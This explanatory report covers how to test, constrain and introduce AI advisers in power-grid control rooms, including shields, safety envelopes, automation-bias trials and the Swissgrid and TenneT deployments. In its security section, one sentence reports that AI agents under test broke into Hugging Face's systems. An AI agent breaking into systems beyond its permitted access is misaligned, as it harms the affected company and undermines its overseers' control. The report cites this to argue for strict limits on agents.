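The 98.4% figure is an average survival time, not a success rate. If we assume, for illustration, that failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of runs failed. That would be one collapse roughly every two and a half years, whereas a target of a million hours between collapses would allow one every 114 years. The test grid is far more fragile than a real one, failing within three days when nobody acts, so this estimate is not a forecast. The paper also reports each controller's peak performance during training,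 which overstates how well they all perform.

Failure rates are higher on larger grids. The controller built for AI4REALNET's 2026 competition, for instance, failed in 9% of its scenarios. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) reports that its method survived up to 284% more steps than PPO on the hardest of three test grids. That figure is an improvement over a weak controller, so a company cannot use it to work out how often the new one fails.

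Measuring only survival can miss less severe problems, since a grid can stay in operation for a month with a line overloaded every afternoon. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) therefore also measures the share of time with an overloaded line and the share with a voltage outside its limits. A company comparing products should ask for both figures and the number of scenarios they are based on.

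### Limiting what the system can do

The simplest protection is a filter that removes forbidden actions, such as switching a line where a crew is working, before the model chooses. Dorfer and colleagues used one in the system that won the 2022 grid competition. Engineers can read and test each rule in the filter, but it blocks only the actions that someone thought to forbid.

A filter can also remove too much. Zetto and colleagues cut the list of 405 actions to 203 by deleting duplicates, and also tried shorter lists of 142 and 82. The controller learned fastest and most steadily with 203. They suggest that the shorter lists left out actions that could have kept the grid running during severe congestion.

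Developers sometimes try to train the model to respect limits instead. A common method subtracts a penalty from its score:

score = reward − Σ λᵢ × (costᵢ − allowanceᵢ),

where each cost adds up the violations of one limit over a period and λᵢ sets how heavily they count. As Marchesini and colleagues explain, such totals are easier to train with, but grid limits apply at every moment. A model can stay within its total allowance and still overload a line today.

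A stronger protection simulates each proposed action and rejects any that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested such a "shield". If an action would load any line above 100% of its limit, the shield searches for the most similar safe action.

In normal conditions, the shield raised average survival from 164 to 188 of 200 steps. When a line failed, the unshielded controller lasted fewer than 50 steps (about four hours) on average. A controller that combined the shield with a higher level of planning survived the whole period. There were only 20 such tests, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, even with no failures observed.

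Shielded runs without a forced line failure lasted an average of 188 out of 200 steps, so some ended early. These results do not support Malik's claim that the shield guarantees safety whatever the quality of the model. The shield checks only one step ahead and does not account for what might fail next, so it can allow a series of acceptable actions that leads to a state with no safe action left.

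A better check would also apply the N-1 rule to each proposal, which takes more computing. The largest grids in *RL2Grid* have 186 lines. Testing one action with all lines in service, and then with each line missing, takes 187 calculations. At an invented 0.01 seconds each, 100 actions would take:

100 × 187 × 0.01 = 187 seconds, or about 3 minutes.

A learned model can shorten this check by estimating which actions are safest. Dogoulis and Cordy use one to predict overloads. On one test grid, their method reached 94.6% of the best available score and made decisions about 200 times faster. If the estimate narrows 100 actions to 5, the full check takes about 9 seconds. The simulator should still make the final check, because the estimating model is also learned and has the same weaknesses.

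**A safety envelope with a backup.** A system that acts on its own needs a safety envelope as well as a check on each proposal, because the grid can become unsafe between actions. The envelope is a set of limits that the AI cannot overstep, enforced by simpler, separately checked software or equipment. When the grid approaches a limit, a simple backup controller takes over, for example by discharging a battery according to a fixed rule.

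The backup must take over while it still has time to succeed. Suppose that a line's limit is 1,000 A, its current can rise by up to 10 A a minute, and the backup needs 5 minutes to take effect. The envelope then has to end at:

1,000 − (5 × 10) = 950 A.

A sudden line failure can raise the current much faster than that, so the envelope must also cover the flows that would follow each plausible outage. The company can then focus its strictest engineering on the envelope and the backup, which follow written rules, and leave developers free to improve the model.

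The envelope limits performance because the AI cannot use the last 50 A of capacity. That may be the capacity the company hoped to gain by using AI. A faster backup, such as a battery that responds in one minute, would restore 40 A of it.

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software meets a requirement for every permitted input. Engineers already use such proofs for some conventional systems, including the control software of the driverless Paris Metro line 14. Neural networks are much harder to verify. In a common type, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a proof for a network with 300 units may have to account for up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and only five inputs. Newer tools can handle far larger networks, but often only for small changes to one known input.

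A proof also covers only the requirement as written. If the limit for line 3 is out of date, the company could prove that the adviser never exceeds the wrong limit. Verification is therefore more practical for the filter, the envelope and the backup than for the model.

### When the system stops and people take over

The last protection is to switch the AI off and return to manual work. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) draw on their decades of control-room experience and list this option among the conditions for staff to accept a tool. They also warn that staff who depend on a tool may be unable to do some tasks without it.

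On a railway, engineers can often make a failure safe by turning the signals red. A power grid has no equivalent because demand and flows keep changing. In Zetto and colleagues' simulation, without any action, the grid collapsed after three days on average. Aircraft cannot stop in the air either. In a failure in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023, the software stopped safely, but people could not replace it.

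The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software, which did not use AI, had to find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It picked Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived.

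The software treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down, as its designers intended, to keep false information from controllers. The backup system had a separate power supply and stood in a separate room, but it ran the same software. When it took over, it received the same plan and shut down too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which cut the rate from about 800 an hour to about 60. The system held enough data for the next four hours, but that data grew less accurate as flights changed.

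| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | NATS, the air traffic company, limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 12:20 | The limit falls to 60 |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 |
| 15:24 | After engineers repair the fault, NATS starts to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limits |

Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The independent panel that wrote the review put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* reports that about 300,000 people had flights cancelled and 95,000 had delays of over three hours.

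The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans since entering service in 2018 without encountering this combination of circumstances. By the 3/n rule, that record was still compatible with a failure rate of one in every 5 million plans. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer failed to implement the requirement, and neither company's tests revealed the omission.

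The repair was slow partly because of staffing. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could fully restart the system needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The team called the manufacturer only after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

NATS calculated that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would require about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not justified. It recommended a review of where NATS needs different software in its backup, and thought the system should have set aside the faulty plan and continued with the others.

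A network company can do the same calculation before it connects an adviser. Suppose that a storm causes 12 overloads an hour, that an operator without the adviser needs 15 minutes for each, and that two operators are on shift. They can handle:

2 × (60 ÷ 15) = 8 overloads an hour.

The other four would go unattended. NATS could keep aircraft on the ground, and a grid company could similarly reduce flows by changing generation. If the company has used the AI to run its lines closer to their limits, it needs a plan for restoring the old margins, and power stations may take hours to respond. How much extra flow it accepts should depend on how quickly operators could remove it by hand.

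### Security and the 2025 guidance

An attacker could also cause a failure by changing the adviser's data. Giving line 3 a false limit could lead to the same dangerous proposal as in the earlier example. The guidance CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 covers both such attacks and ordinary failures.

| Subject | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Drift | Test and update models regularly, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems |
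| Explainability | Use readable models where possible, and log inputs and outputs; whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial control is an open question |
| Security | Send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network, and test it with simulated attacks |
| Failsafes | Plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its failures to existing emergency procedures |
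| Language models | Almost certainly do not use them for safety decisions |

The security advice is harder to follow for software that advises operators than for software that only predicts maintenance. The safest arrangement sends data in one direction, but operators benefit from seeing proposals on the grid display they already use, which requires a path back. A company could limit that path to short messages in a fixed format, such as the number of an approved switching action, and have a separate program reject everything else.

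The agencies also want suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI, to report when they discover that it can give improper advice, and to let network companies switch AI features off. The guidance is voluntary, so network companies will need to negotiate these terms in their contracts. The guidance also sets no acceptable failure rate, so a company that follows all of it still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

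Language models pose an additional problem for testing because developers usually build some randomness into them. A model that answers a question well in a test may answer it differently later. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, uses language models in its GridMind software to coordinate studies of the grid, but takes every number from conventional tools and verifies it. This limits the harm from invented figures, although the language model can still choose the wrong study.

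AI agents need especially strict limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A safety case for an adviser should concentrate on smaller attacks that use the adviser's own data and connections, rather than on the largest imaginable attacks. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion in damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

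### When many companies use AI

A safety case normally covers one system, but several AI systems may act on the same grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, simulates this situation. According to RAND's summary, the grid's performance declined as more "operators" used AI. The operators in the model are power producers and companies that buy electricity for groups of customers, not control-room staff.

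Each player repeatedly chooses how much power to produce or consume. Players with AI can consider every option, while the others consider only options close to their current choice. A player chooses option *a*, with payoff *u(a)*, with a probability of:

exp(T × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(T × u) over all the options considered.

A higher *T* makes the best option more likely to be chosen, but a bad option always has a small chance of being chosen too. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of AI use, with between 1 and 12 AI players on each side of the market.

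With few AI players, the combined benefit to all players rose to its highest level and stayed there. With more AI players, it rose faster, but more of the simulations then fell to a much worse state and stayed there. Tapia and colleagues attribute these falls to AI players being able to make large bad changes, whereas a player without AI can make only small ones, which the next player can correct.

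The decline appeared in only one of the four uses of AI they modelled, and not when AI let players decide more often, lose their connection less often or choose the best option more reliably. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. The paper is therefore weak evidence that AI will make real grids less stable, particularly because real grids have operators who can coordinate a response.

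The mechanism is still plausible. In the model, the drift to the worse state disappeared when the researchers restricted AI players to options near their current choice, although the final result was somewhat lower than in the best cases with few AI players. A network company could similarly limit how much its AI may change the flow to a neighbouring grid in one step, so that the neighbour's operators have time to respond.

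## Testing the system with operators before it goes live

A safety case can show that a separate check catches dangerous switching actions, but it is weak evidence of how operators will use the system's advice. Operators should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. To find out whether they do, a company has to test the system and its operators together and include some wrong advice in the tests.

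### Three stages, each with a reason to stop

Cheap tests should come first because they can reveal faults before the company has spent much on the design. In an expert walkthrough, experienced operators go through past cases step by step with a prototype. In simulator trials, professional crews work realistic shifts with the tool. In shadow mode, the system runs on live data without affecting the network.

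| Stage | What the company measures | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Expert walkthrough | Which proposals experts consider unsafe or impractical, and whether they can find the consequences on the screen | An unsafe proposal that no existing check would catch |
| Simulator trials | Correct decisions with and without the tool, decision time, awareness, workload and recovery after failures | Crews decide worse with the tool than without it, or miss the deadline when it fails |
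| Shadow mode | How many proposals use current data, pass the simulator check and arrive in time | An unsafe proposal passes the check, or proposals often arrive after the last time to decide |

The company should set exact limits for stopping before each stage begins, since a team that has worked on a tool for two years will easily find excuses for a poor result. If engineers can correct the fault that led to a stop, they repeat the stage with the new version.

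The first two stages have precedents in nuclear power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) describes a Canadian project in which operators walked through changes to a shutdown system on a static mock-up before trying them in a full-scale simulator. In a Korean project, the first stage had to demonstrate that the design had no "show stopper". One reason the agency gives for testing parts of a control room separately is that operators can make up for a poor alarm system by using other displays, so a successful trial of the whole room may hide the fault.

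Experts can also notice dangers that statistics miss. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS put two AI agents through simulator exams from its course for new controllers. Instructors watched each agent control a fictional sector for three half-hour runs, and an assessor then graded it. On its second attempt, one agent, Hawk, passed in planning, coordination and controlling but failed in safety. The assessor noted that Hawk had kept aircraft far enough apart throughout, which would have earned it a perfect score on a count of aircraft that came too close. But the assessor also noted that it had given one unsafe instruction and had six times failed to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if a pilot responds late or the weather changes.

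When at least seven instructors independently graded the same 19 runs, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, which is well above chance but far from perfect. A company should therefore ask several experts. The exam also tested the agents alone, so it doesn't show how controllers would respond to the agents' advice.

Shadow mode has a similar limitation if operators do not see the system's proposals. But it does test the system with real delays, missing measurements and late maintenance reports, which simulators often leave out. A disagreement between the system and the operator does not prove that either was wrong.

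The company also needs to run shadow mode long enough to detect rare unsafe proposals. In the earlier example with 400 overloads a year, three months would produce about 100. If the system's proposals for all 100 were safe, the true rate of unsafe proposals could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule.

### What to measure in the simulator

To measure situation awareness, researchers can pause the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators which line is closest to its limit or what would happen if another line failed. They then compare the answers with the simulator's data, a technique known as SAGAT. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is quicker but less reliable. *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure* (Kovesdi, 2024) analysed ratings from ten licensed operators at three US nuclear plants. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent answers, the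 workload questions scored 0.79 and the awareness questions only 0.48. One likely reason is that people cannot report what they have not noticed.

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload, NASA-TLX, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. A low workload score can be a good sign, but it can also mean that operators have stopped checking the system's advice. The company should therefore also record how many simulations operators run before accepting a proposal.

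Decision time runs from the alarm to the operator's order. The number of late decisions is a more useful measure than the average decision time, which can hide missed deadlines. Suppose a crew has 15 minutes to make each decision, and makes 18 decisions in 8 minutes each and two in 18 minutes each. The average is 9 minutes, but the crew has missed two deadlines.

To test recovery after the tool fails, the company needs to measure how long the crew takes to notice the failure and how long it then takes to bring the network back within its limits. More manual practice may help the crew restore the network faster, but it will do little to help them notice the failure sooner if the display gives no sign of it.

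Trust questionnaires record what operators think of the tool, which may differ from how they use it. An operator who distrusts the tool may still follow it when there is no time to check, and one who trusts it completely may still simulate every proposal because the procedure requires it. The company should compare the questionnaire ratings with how often each operator checks proposals, accepts right ones and rejects wrong ones.

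### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by ordering action A although line 3 has a lower limit that day. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made this error in 2003, after their alarms had stopped. The opposite problem is disuse, where operators reject or ignore advice that would have helped.

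| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Disuse |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) sorted answers into these four groups in an aircraft-identification task for cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Both the cadets and the public rejected right advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, and cadets are still in training, but the result suggests that a company should look for both problems. It should calculate separate rates for right and wrong advice, because a system that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

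Operators can rely appropriately on an imperfect tool. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that they work safely with tools that are not always dependable. They learn from daily use and from colleagues when each tool is likely to fail and how to work around it. A crew with one day of training on a new adviser lacks this knowledge, so the company should let crews practise for several sessions before it draws conclusions.

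### How a higher acceptance rate can make results worse

Judging an adviser by how often operators accept its proposals can mislead managers. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 right and 50 wrong, and operators solve 90% of the cases in which they reject its recommendation. The company compares the original display with a more persuasive one.

| | Original display | More persuasive display |
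|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 931 of 950 | 950 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Cases operators reject | 39 | 5 |
| Rejected cases they solve | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| Correct outcomes | 966.1 (96.6%) | 954.5 (about 95.5%) |

The system alone would be correct in 95% of cases and the operator alone in 90%. With the original display, the two together are correct more often than either alone. With the persuasive display, the acceptance rate is higher, but operators add less than half a percentage point to the system's own accuracy.

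The persuasive display leads operators to accept 19 more right recommendations, but they would have solved 17.1 of those cases anyway, so the gain is only 1.9. It also leads them to accept 15 more wrong ones, of which they would otherwise have solved 13.5. The net loss is:

13.5 − 1.9 = 11.6 correct outcomes.

The example assumes that operators do as well on the cases where they reject the advice as on any others. The rejected cases may be harder than average, since they include ones the adviser got wrong. With the original display, operators must solve at least 19 of the 39 rejected cases (49%) to match the system alone.

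*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment where the AI was right 75% of the time. With a richer display, participants followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8%, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. They were more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The share of appropriate responses still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right and participants had been rejecting much of it. A more persuasive display can help people who reject too much good advice, but it does harm in the control-room example, because operators there already accept nearly all the right advice.

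### When people and AI do better together

With the original display in the example, the person and the machine together do better than either alone, as many projects promise. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether this happens using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A positive value means that the pair did better.

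| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choices among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

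People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

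In the control-room example, the system is right more often than the operator. In these experiments, human-AI pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when that was the case. A company should therefore demonstrate the 96.6% in testing rather than expect it. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, so the company cannot count on either to produce the gain.

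The figures transfer poorly to trained operators. The participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and results varied greatly between experiments. The type of participant had no significant effect, but this comparison does not cover crews who train together and can simulate a proposal before accepting it. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. An AI adviser without access to the operator's telephone calls may be unable to do the job alone on a difficult day. The results are still a good reason to test both the system alone and the operator alone in every trial, because a company needs both comparisons to tell whether combining them improves performance.

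### How professionals respond to wrong advice

The best recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%, despite their training and freedom to ignore the advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

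Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in another preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of the AI's six recommendations were again wrong. Half of the 72 doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which combined ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effects of the two kinds of information. A grid company could build a stronger version of the traffic light from simulated power flows, provided the simulator took its limits from a separate source.

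Experience reduces the errors people make when an AI's suggestion is wrong, but does not eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

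Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. In a 2024 trial summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good answers or not known how to obtain them.

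None of these trials involved control rooms. The doctors judged written cases without a crew or a simulator, and in the two Pakistani trials half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a company would tolerate. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller for grid operators, but the trials give no reason to assume that professional training removes it.

### Designing failure trials

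Crews need to experience the ways the tool could realistically fail. For air traffic, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists incorrect input, wrong predictions, solutions that remove one conflict but create another, and information the controller has but the AI lacks. The table adapts such failures to the congestion adviser.

| Failure | How to stage it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible error | The adviser proposes action A with yesterday's limit for line 3 | Whether the operator finds the overload before ordering the switching |
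| Missing data | A field crew telephones with a restriction that the adviser does not have | Whether the operator still accepts a proposal that breaks it |
| Time pressure | A wrong proposal arrives 4 minutes before the last time to decide | Whether the operator uses 3 of them for a simulation |
| Silent failure | The display looks normal, but its data stopped updating 20 minutes ago | How long the crew takes to notice |
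| Sudden loss | The adviser disappears after the second step of a five-step plan | Whether the crew can finish or reverse the plan safely |

Engineers can take the wrong proposals for the test from the adviser's own failures in earlier tests. An absurd proposal, such as disconnecting a whole city, would test very little because anyone would reject it. The wrong proposals should look the same as the right ones and come after enough good advice for operators to form a habit of accepting it. For this reason, the first ten suggestions in the mammography study were all correct.

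If 5% of the system's proposals are wrong and an operator handles 20 cases in a test session, the operator will see only about one error. Adding more errors gives the company more data, but operators who have seen three in an hour will check everything and do better than they would in ordinary work. One solution is to keep the error rate realistic in the first sessions and analyse separately how each operator responds to the first error they see. Later sessions can contain many more errors.

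Operators should know beforehand that some sessions will include faulty advice, but not which ones. The results, like operators' reasons for rejecting advice, should stay out of performance reviews. Each test of a tool failure needs a matching session without the tool, because a crew that misses the deadline after the tool becomes unavailable might also have missed it if they had never had the tool.

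### What eight operators can show

Few operators are available for such trials. Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with eight senior operators at TenneT, and *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) drew on five crews of licensed nuclear operators.

Eight people are enough to find most serious design faults. If a confusing label would mislead 30% of operators, the chance that it misleads at least one of the eight is:

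1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%.

For a fault that misleads only 5% of operators, the chance is 34%, so a trial would probably miss it.

Even if every operator in a small test answers correctly, the result gives limited reassurance. If all eight operators reject a wrong proposal, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar operators who would accept it is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. If the eight are the company's entire staff for the job, the test covers everyone who will use the tool, but only in one case on one day. It doesn't show how they would respond at four in the morning, or how a new recruit would respond.

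Small groups are better suited to comparisons in which each operator works both with and without the tool, half of them starting with it and half without. With eight operators, if the tool made no difference, the chance that all eight would do better with it is 1 in 2⁸, or 0.4%. If they work in crews of two, there are only four results to compare, and the chance rises to 1 in 16, or about 6%.

The choice of measure matters even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p₁* and *p₂*, a trial needs roughly this many cases for each display:

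7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The two displays in the earlier example led to correct outcomes in 96.6% and about 95.5% of cases. Detecting that difference would take about 4,400 cases with each display, or 550 for each operator. Operators accepted 60% of wrong recommendations with the first display and 90% with the second. Detecting this larger difference would take about 30 wrong recommendations with each display, or four for each operator. In practice, the company would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

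People other than working operators can take part in the early tests. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the US nuclear regulator worked with the University of Central Florida to test students on simplified control-room tasks, because it could not recruit enough trained operators. The regulator's programme also includes formerly licensed operators and plant designers. A grid company could ask retired operators or trainees to compare displays, and save its own crews' time for the failure trials. But students cannot show whether an operator with ten years' experience would notice that line 3's limit is out of date.

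## Introducing the system in a live control room

A tool that has passed its trials can still fail in daily use if operators don't open it. The company also has to decide how much authority to give the system once it is live, and who can revoke that authority. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, turned a little-used advisory tool into an automatic system, while TenneT, another European grid company, has kept GridOptions as an advisory tool.

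### From advice to automatic action, and back

After a period in shadow mode, a company can extend the system's authority in three steps. Before the first step, the company should write down the conditions for extending or reducing that authority.

| Step | What the system does | Evidence needed to go further | Signs that call for a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows options; the operator chooses one and does the switching | Operators use it in most suitable cases and reject wrong advice in tests | An unsafe proposal passes the simulator check, or proposals arrive too late |
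| Consent | Sends the commands after the operator approves | Operators rarely need to correct a proposal, and the backup has worked in drills | Operators approve within seconds without checking, or override far more often than before |
| Automatic action | Acts within a safety envelope and informs the operator | None, but the permission expires unless the company renews it | The system keeps reaching the edge of its envelope, or crews do badly in exercises without it |

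Some tools don't need to go through all three steps. A congestion adviser could stay at the second step permanently, since operators usually have time to approve each action. A company can also promote one type of action at a time, such as reconnecting a line after maintenance, and leave the rest as advice.

Giving the system more authority should require evidence and a formal decision, but a shift supervisor should be able to order a return to the previous level at once. If the supervisor had to prove a fault first, the system would keep its authority while people argued about the evidence.

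The company also needs a way to tell a real change from a bad week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators at the consent step normally override 5% of proposals. With 400 overloads a year, the system makes about 33 proposals a month, so a typical month has:

33 × 5% ≈ 1.7 overrides.

If nothing has changed, the chance of six or more overrides in a month is only about 0.5%, so six would be a sensible trigger for returning the system to an advisory role while engineers investigate. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because the proposals may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking them. Recording how often operators run a simulation before they approve a proposal helps to distinguish the two explanations.

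Even if all 400 proposals in a year at the consent step were safe, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 0.75% by the 3/n rule, or three a year. Automatic action therefore needs a safety envelope, however good the record looks.

### How Swissgrid's adviser became an autopilot

Control energy is electricity that a network company calls on at short notice to correct a difference between supply and demand. Swissgrid's operators had to estimate how large the difference would become and activate the right amount in the cheapest market. They had the necessary data but often lacked the time to analyse it.

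*Artificial intelligence in grid operations* is Swissgrid's own account of how it automated this work, written by Steiner, a communication manager at the company. The idea came from several master's theses, and a team from the technology, market and operations departments developed it into a tool called the Optimizer. The tool depended on a new internal platform for processing data.

The first version gave advice, and the control room was sceptical. Operators had activated control energy for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because using it took so much time. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a small effort adds up. If an operator makes 40 balancing decisions in a shift and consulting the adviser takes 3 minutes each time, the adviser takes up:

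40 × 3 minutes = 2 hours of the shift.

After open discussions about why the tool was not working in practice, Swissgrid brought a team of interns into the control centre. They helped raise the tool's usage until the automatic version was ready. At a joint meeting, the teams decided to try full automation, with attention from management and a shared goal of maximising usage. They put the autopilot into operation between January and May 2025.

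The Optimizer now forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval. Operators oversee the process and regularly check the results. Swissgrid plans to expand the software into a family of products for other balancing tasks.

Automation removed the work of consulting the adviser, which had been one of the main reasons operators didn't use it. But operators no longer choose each time whether to consult it, so the usage figure is now almost meaningless as a sign of approval. High usage was a risky goal even before automation, because interns can make sure that someone opens a tool even if its advice is no better than the operators' own decisions.

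Steiner gives no figures for costs, errors or overrides, and does not report which tests the Optimizer had to pass before it could act alone. He also describes no period in which it acted only with an operator's consent. Swissgrid may have had good evidence that it did not publish. An outsider would need at least three figures to judge the result:

- the cost of balancing the same days with the operators' decisions and with the Optimizer's
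- how often operators reversed an activation or switched the autopilot off
- how often the Optimizer activated too much or too little, and by how much.

The first comparison should replay the same days with and without the system, because prices and weather change. Costs could fall after the launch just because the month was less windy.

Balancing errors are also easier to correct than line-switching errors. If the software activates somewhat too much energy, the company pays for it and can soon correct it, while faster automatic reserves keep the frequency stable. Repeated errors in the same direction could still use up those reserves, so an autopilot for balancing needs limits. A wrong switching action can overload another line within minutes. Swissgrid's experience is therefore encouraging for automating frequent decisions with small, correctable errors, but it is weak evidence for letting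 software reconfigure a grid.

### How GridOptions searches for switching plans

TenneT developed GridOptions to help operators relieve congestion by changing how lines connect at substations. In *GridOptions Tool* (2024), Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version, which covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Land there is relatively cheap, and many developers want to connect solar parks.

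Operators check the next day's grid security the evening before, so the software can take about an hour. It produces plans that specify the grid's layout for every period of the day, in five stages:

1. It calculates the power flows for all permitted layouts, both with all equipment working and after each single failure. A simplified method makes this fast. The software leaves out layouts in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
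2. It selects layouts that stay within limits for long periods. It takes the longest-lasting one first, then looks at the period with the fewest options and adds the longest-lasting layout available there.
3. It combines the layouts into plans for the whole day and searches for the best plan under many different sets of priorities.
4. It groups plans that switch the same substations and picks the best few from each group, leaving 20 to 30 plans.
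5. The simulator that TenneT already uses in operations recalculates the flows for these plans in full.

The third stage produces a varied set of options. The software gives each plan a weighted score based on its power flows, the amount of switching and the complexity of the layouts, and a standard shortest-path method finds the plan with the lowest score. The software then changes the weights at random and searches again.

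Suppose the grid starts the day in layout 1, where line loading adds 1 penalty point in the morning, 4 at midday and 1 in the evening. Layout 2 would add 1 point at midday and 3 in the evening. Each change of layout adds another *w* points.

| Plan | Cost | If *w* = 1 | If *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep layout 1 all day | 1 + 4 + 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Change to layout 2 at midday and keep it | 1 + 1 + 3 + *w* | 6 | 7 |
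| Change at midday and back in the evening | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2*w* | 5 | 7 |

The best plan changes the layout twice with a weight of 1 and not at all with a weight of 2. A tool with one fixed weight would show only one of these plans. GridOptions follows the evaluative approach to decision support, so it can show both and leave the choice to the operator, who may know, for example, that a field crew is unavailable that evening.

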